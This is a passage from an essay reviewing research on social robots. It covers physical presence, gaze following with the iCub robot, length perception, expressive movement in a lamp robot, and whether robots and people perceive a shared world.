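Many social robots give information, encouragement or company, and rarely need to move anything. A character on a screen would be cheaper. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) reviewed 65 studies from 2003 to 2017 that bear on whether a physical body measurably affects social interaction. They note that a body gives an agent more ways to communicate, such as gestures and how close it stands, and cite earlier work in which people found physical robots more engaging and trustworthy than agents without bodies.

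A robot in the room has a body and is physically present, while a cartoon on a screen is neither embodied nor present. In 2015 Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments and tried to separate the effects of the two. People generally found robots more persuasive, and judged them more favourably, when the robots were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. But people responded no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character. Being in the same place therefore seemed to matter more than having a body.

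A robot's physical presence can also affect how well people do a task. In 2012 Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues had 100 people solve logic puzzles. Some got advice tailored to their play from a robot beside them, and others got it from a video of the robot or from its voice alone. Two other groups got random advice or none. People with the robot beside them improved their solving times the most.

These experiments mostly used robots with limited conversational ability, so a robot's advantage over a screen might be different now that a phone can hold a fluent conversation. They also measured liking, persuasion and performance, which don't show whether people understood the robot. A person can learn more from a robot in the room and still be wrong about which objects it can see.

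### Following a robot's gaze

Agnieszka Wykowska's group at the Italian Institute of Technology has studied whether a robot's gaze directs people's attention. In a typical experiment, the child-sized humanoid iCub sits between two screens and turns its head and eyes towards one of them. A letter then appears on one of the screens, and the participant presses a key to identify it. If people answer faster when the letter appears where iCub is looking, their attention has probably followed its gaze.

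In 2018 Kyveli Kompatsiari and colleagues found this effect when iCub had first looked the participant in the eye, but not when it had looked away. The effect appeared even though iCub's gaze gave no useful clue to where the letter would appear. In 2021 Marwen Belkaid and colleagues had people play a game against iCub in which each player had to decide whether to give way. People took longer to decide when the robot looked at them just before they chose.

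People's beliefs about a robot, as well as its movements, affect how they respond to it. In 2012 Eva Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues showed people pictures of a robot's face whose eyes turned to one side. The eyes affected people's attention more when people believed that a human was controlling the robot's gaze.

In these experiments, the person's attention responds to the robot's apparent attention, which is only half of joint attention. A robot can produce this effect by turning its head on a timer, without detecting the letter or the person.

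### Judging lengths with a robot

Working with a robot may also change how people perceive the things in front of them. When people judge a series of lengths, they tend to make long ones too short and short ones too long, because their judgements drift towards the average of what they have seen before. A simple model is

$$\hat{L}=wL+(1-w)M$$

where $L$ is the true length, $M$ is the average of earlier lengths, and $w$ is the weight that the person gives to the present one.

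In *Interacting with a Social Robot Affects Visual Perception of Space* (2020), Mazzola, Aroyo and colleagues had the humanoid robot iCub show people lengths to reproduce. The robot behaved like a social partner in one condition and like a mechanical arm in the other, but showed the same lengths in both. When it behaved socially, people relied significantly less on earlier lengths to reproduce the current one. In a related study by the group, people also reproduced lengths more accurately with the social robot.

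A made-up example shows how this could bring two people's perceptions closer together. Ana has been looking at lengths that average 8 centimetres, and Ben at lengths that average 12. Both now see a 10-centimetre line. If $w=0.7$, Ana judges it to be 9.4 centimetres and Ben 10.6, a difference of 1.2 centimetres. If $w=0.9$, they judge it to be 9.8 and 10.2, and the difference falls to 0.4.

In this example, each person's judgement moves closer to the line's actual length. People can rely less on earlier lengths without adopting the robot's perception. To test whether they have adopted it, researchers could give the robot a consistent error, such as judging every line a centimetre too long, and see whether people start to make the same error.

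Physical coupling to a robot may affect how people perceive the space near its body. IIT's *Humans sense a collaborating robot as part of their “extended” body* describes an experiment in which people and the robot iCub sliced a bar of soap by taking turns pulling a steel wire. Afterwards, people reacted faster to images that appeared near the robot's hand. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people's unconscious map of their own body had extended to include the hand, as it can include a tennis racket. A racket does not share its player's world, so this result too concerns only the person's perception.

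### Appearance and expressive movement

The more human a robot looks, the more people expect it to explain itself as a person would. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* reports a study in which 180 people in the UK each saw a picture of one of three household robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot looks like a machine with an arm, Nao like a small humanoid, and Nadine almost like a woman. Participants read descriptions of ten things the robot had done, such as separating light and dark laundry, and wrote the explanation they would expect from it.

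The researchers counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could perceive, think, want, feel or choose. They classed 64 per cent of the explanations for the Toyota robot as anthropomorphic, compared with 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine, so a machine-like appearance reduced such explanations only slightly. But of the 1,800 explanations, only four mentioned a feeling and two a choice. People mostly expected the robots to refer to what they had noticed, knew or were trying to achieve, and these descriptions can be true in a functional sense.

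The standard for anthropomorphism was also broad. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because it implies that the robot had perceived the fridge, though someone could write it without attributing any human quality to the robot. Participants saw only pictures, so the study can't show whether they would still have these expectations after a week with the robot.

Movement can make a robot seem attentive without making it look human. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a robot at Apple in the form of a desk lamp, with a jointed arm and a head containing a light, a projector and a camera. They describe a good movement $\tau$ as one that maximises

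$$F(\tau)+\gamma E(\tau)$$

where $F$ measures how well the movement achieves its practical goal, $E$ measures how well it expresses things like intention and attention, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to expression. With $\gamma=0$, the lamp simply turns to the book it has to light. With a higher $\gamma$, it might glance at the book first, so that the reader knows where it is about to move. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls a movement legible if it helps an observer work out the robot's goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

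Twenty-one people at the company watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks with and without expressive movements. They rated each version from 0 to 100 on qualities such as engagement, intelligence and human-likeness. The expressive lamp averaged 56 and the plain one 29. The difference was clearest in social tasks, such as conversation and playing music. In practical tasks, the two versions did not differ significantly in how intelligent or engaging they seemed. One participant warned that people might lose patience with the extra movements. Older participants liked the expressive lamp less than younger ones did.

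Expressive movement can also give people accurate information about a robot. In one of the practical tasks, a person asks the lamp to move to a place it can't reach. The expressive version stretches as far as it can, looks back at the person and shakes its head. Someone watching learns how far the lamp can reach, much as the blocks on the table show the limit of Pepper's sight.

### A substitute person or another species

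Designers can respond to this in two broad ways. One is to make robots as human-like as possible, so that people can use what they already know about each other. The other is to treat meeting a robot as meeting another species, and help people learn what that species can do.

Supporters of the first approach can cite the effects of eye contact and the deeper eye sockets that helped people judge what Pepper could see. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sockets helped because people could compare them with their own eyes. A newcomer also needs no training to understand a nod or a glance. This matters in a hospital corridor or a shop, where people may meet a robot only once and have no time to learn about it as participants did in the curtain experiment.

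The second approach is called ethorobotics, after ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Communicative Robot Signals*: people and animals have different abilities, can begin a relationship at any age, and manage without the animal using words, all of which can also be true of people and robots. They also use Csányi and Kampis's distinction between two types of communication. In type I, a signal has exactly the same function for sender and receiver, which is rare even within one species. In type II, the functions match only partially. Communication between species is always type II, and on this view so is communication between people and robots.

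Sandry's examples of machinelike robots that people find communicative fit this approach, and other writers have reached similar conclusions. Mark Coeckelbergh uses people's relations with animals to understand how robots appear to us and how we can relate to them. In *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling argues that we should compare robots with animals rather than people, because animals have long worked alongside us by supplying abilities we lack. Someone who takes this approach would want people to perceive a robot's real social capacities, as in Seibt's idea of sociomorphing.

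Two experiments that Holthaus and colleagues summarise support the second approach. In one, a robot led participants to two sources of sound using signals modelled on those of hearing dogs, which alert deaf people to sounds. In the other, a robot waited for a lift among people in a lobby. It caused more confusion when it joined the back of the group and tried to take its turn as a person would than when it waited at a fixed spot and entered last. People may have assumed from its human-like behaviour that it knew more about queuing than it did.

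But imitating an animal can mislead people. Someone who meets a dog-shaped robot might expect it to smell food or hear a car before they do. Dogs are also good at following human pointing, an ability engineers have to build into a robot. Behaviour borrowed from dogs works partly because many people have known dogs all their lives, and designers give much the same reason for borrowing human behaviour.

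The evidence favours matching a robot's signals to its abilities rather than giving it any particular shape. Deeper eye sockets, though human-like, helped because their depth matched the camera's field of view. Eyes not connected to a camera would have the opposite effect, however natural they looked.

### A room for cats and a robot

Neither approach is much use unless the robot and its partners can both deal with the place they are in. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes Cat Royale, an art project in which three cats spent six hours a day for twelve days in an enclosure with a robot arm. The arm waved feathers, dragged strings and offered treats. It offered more than 500 activities, or about seven an hour.

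The cats did not need to understand the arm, as long as they could see the string move and chase it. The robot's system tracked the cats, tried to learn what each one liked and suggested games. The string had a similar role to the bees' nest that honeyguides and people both use, but only the cats wanted to catch it.

Schneiders and colleagues emphasize that the cats' surroundings had to be designed as well as the robot. The artists gave the cats high perches and dens where they could get away from the robot, and chose racks and toys that its arm could handle. Throughout the project, people could overrule the system's choice of game, and they scored the cats' stress from fully relaxed to terrified. The project shows that designers can build a place where cats and a robot interact, but it relied on so much human help that it is weak evidence that they could interact without it.

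The same principle applies to places that robots share with people. Schneiders and colleagues mention Moxi, a hospital robot that had trouble with the many different doors. The solution was to put robot-readable stickers on them. A person and Moxi could then find and use the same door, although they relied on different features of it.

### Seeming to share a world

A person's impression of sharing a world with a robot can change even when the functional Umwelten of both stay the same. Suppose there are ten objects on a table, and the person can see all of them but the robot can see only five.

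| Situation | Objects both can detect | Objects the person judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person assumes that the robot sees everything | 5 | 5 |
| Marks on the table show where its view ends | 5 | 10 |
| A second camera covers the rest, and the marks are gone | 10 | 10 |
| A second camera covers the rest, but the old marks remain | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, the impression of a shared world is both strongest and least accurate. The marks improve the person's judgement without giving the robot any new abilities. In the last row, the robot can detect more than before, but the person doesn't know this and will fetch five objects that the robot could have passed.

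In several of the experiments, people had the impression that they and the robot perceived the same things, even though what they perceived overlapped little or not at all. The Pepper robot in the curtain videos had no working vision, yet people predicted where it would point based on what they thought it had seen. In Apple's videos, the lamp followed movements that researchers and animators had recorded in advance, but one participant remarked that "the robot and the person are looking at the same note".

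One can test for overlap by disturbing the surroundings and watching the robot, as in the test for coupling. If someone slid the note across the desk, a lamp that was tracking it would turn its head, while one replaying a recorded movement would keep facing the empty spot. A test for joint attention in the functional sense would also have to check whether the lamp responded when the person looked away from the note.

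Even a robot that passed both tests might not experience the note. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues point out in *Human Experience And Robotic Experience* that roboticists use "experience" to mean the data a robot collects and learns from, whereas a person's experience also belongs to someone with a point of view, moods and a past.

Designers can often increase the functional overlap cheaply. A strip of opaque tape across the glass door in the office would reflect the robot's laser pulses and be easy for anyone approaching to see. The robot could then map the door, and a person who saw the robot slow down in front of the tape would have good reason to think it had detected the door.
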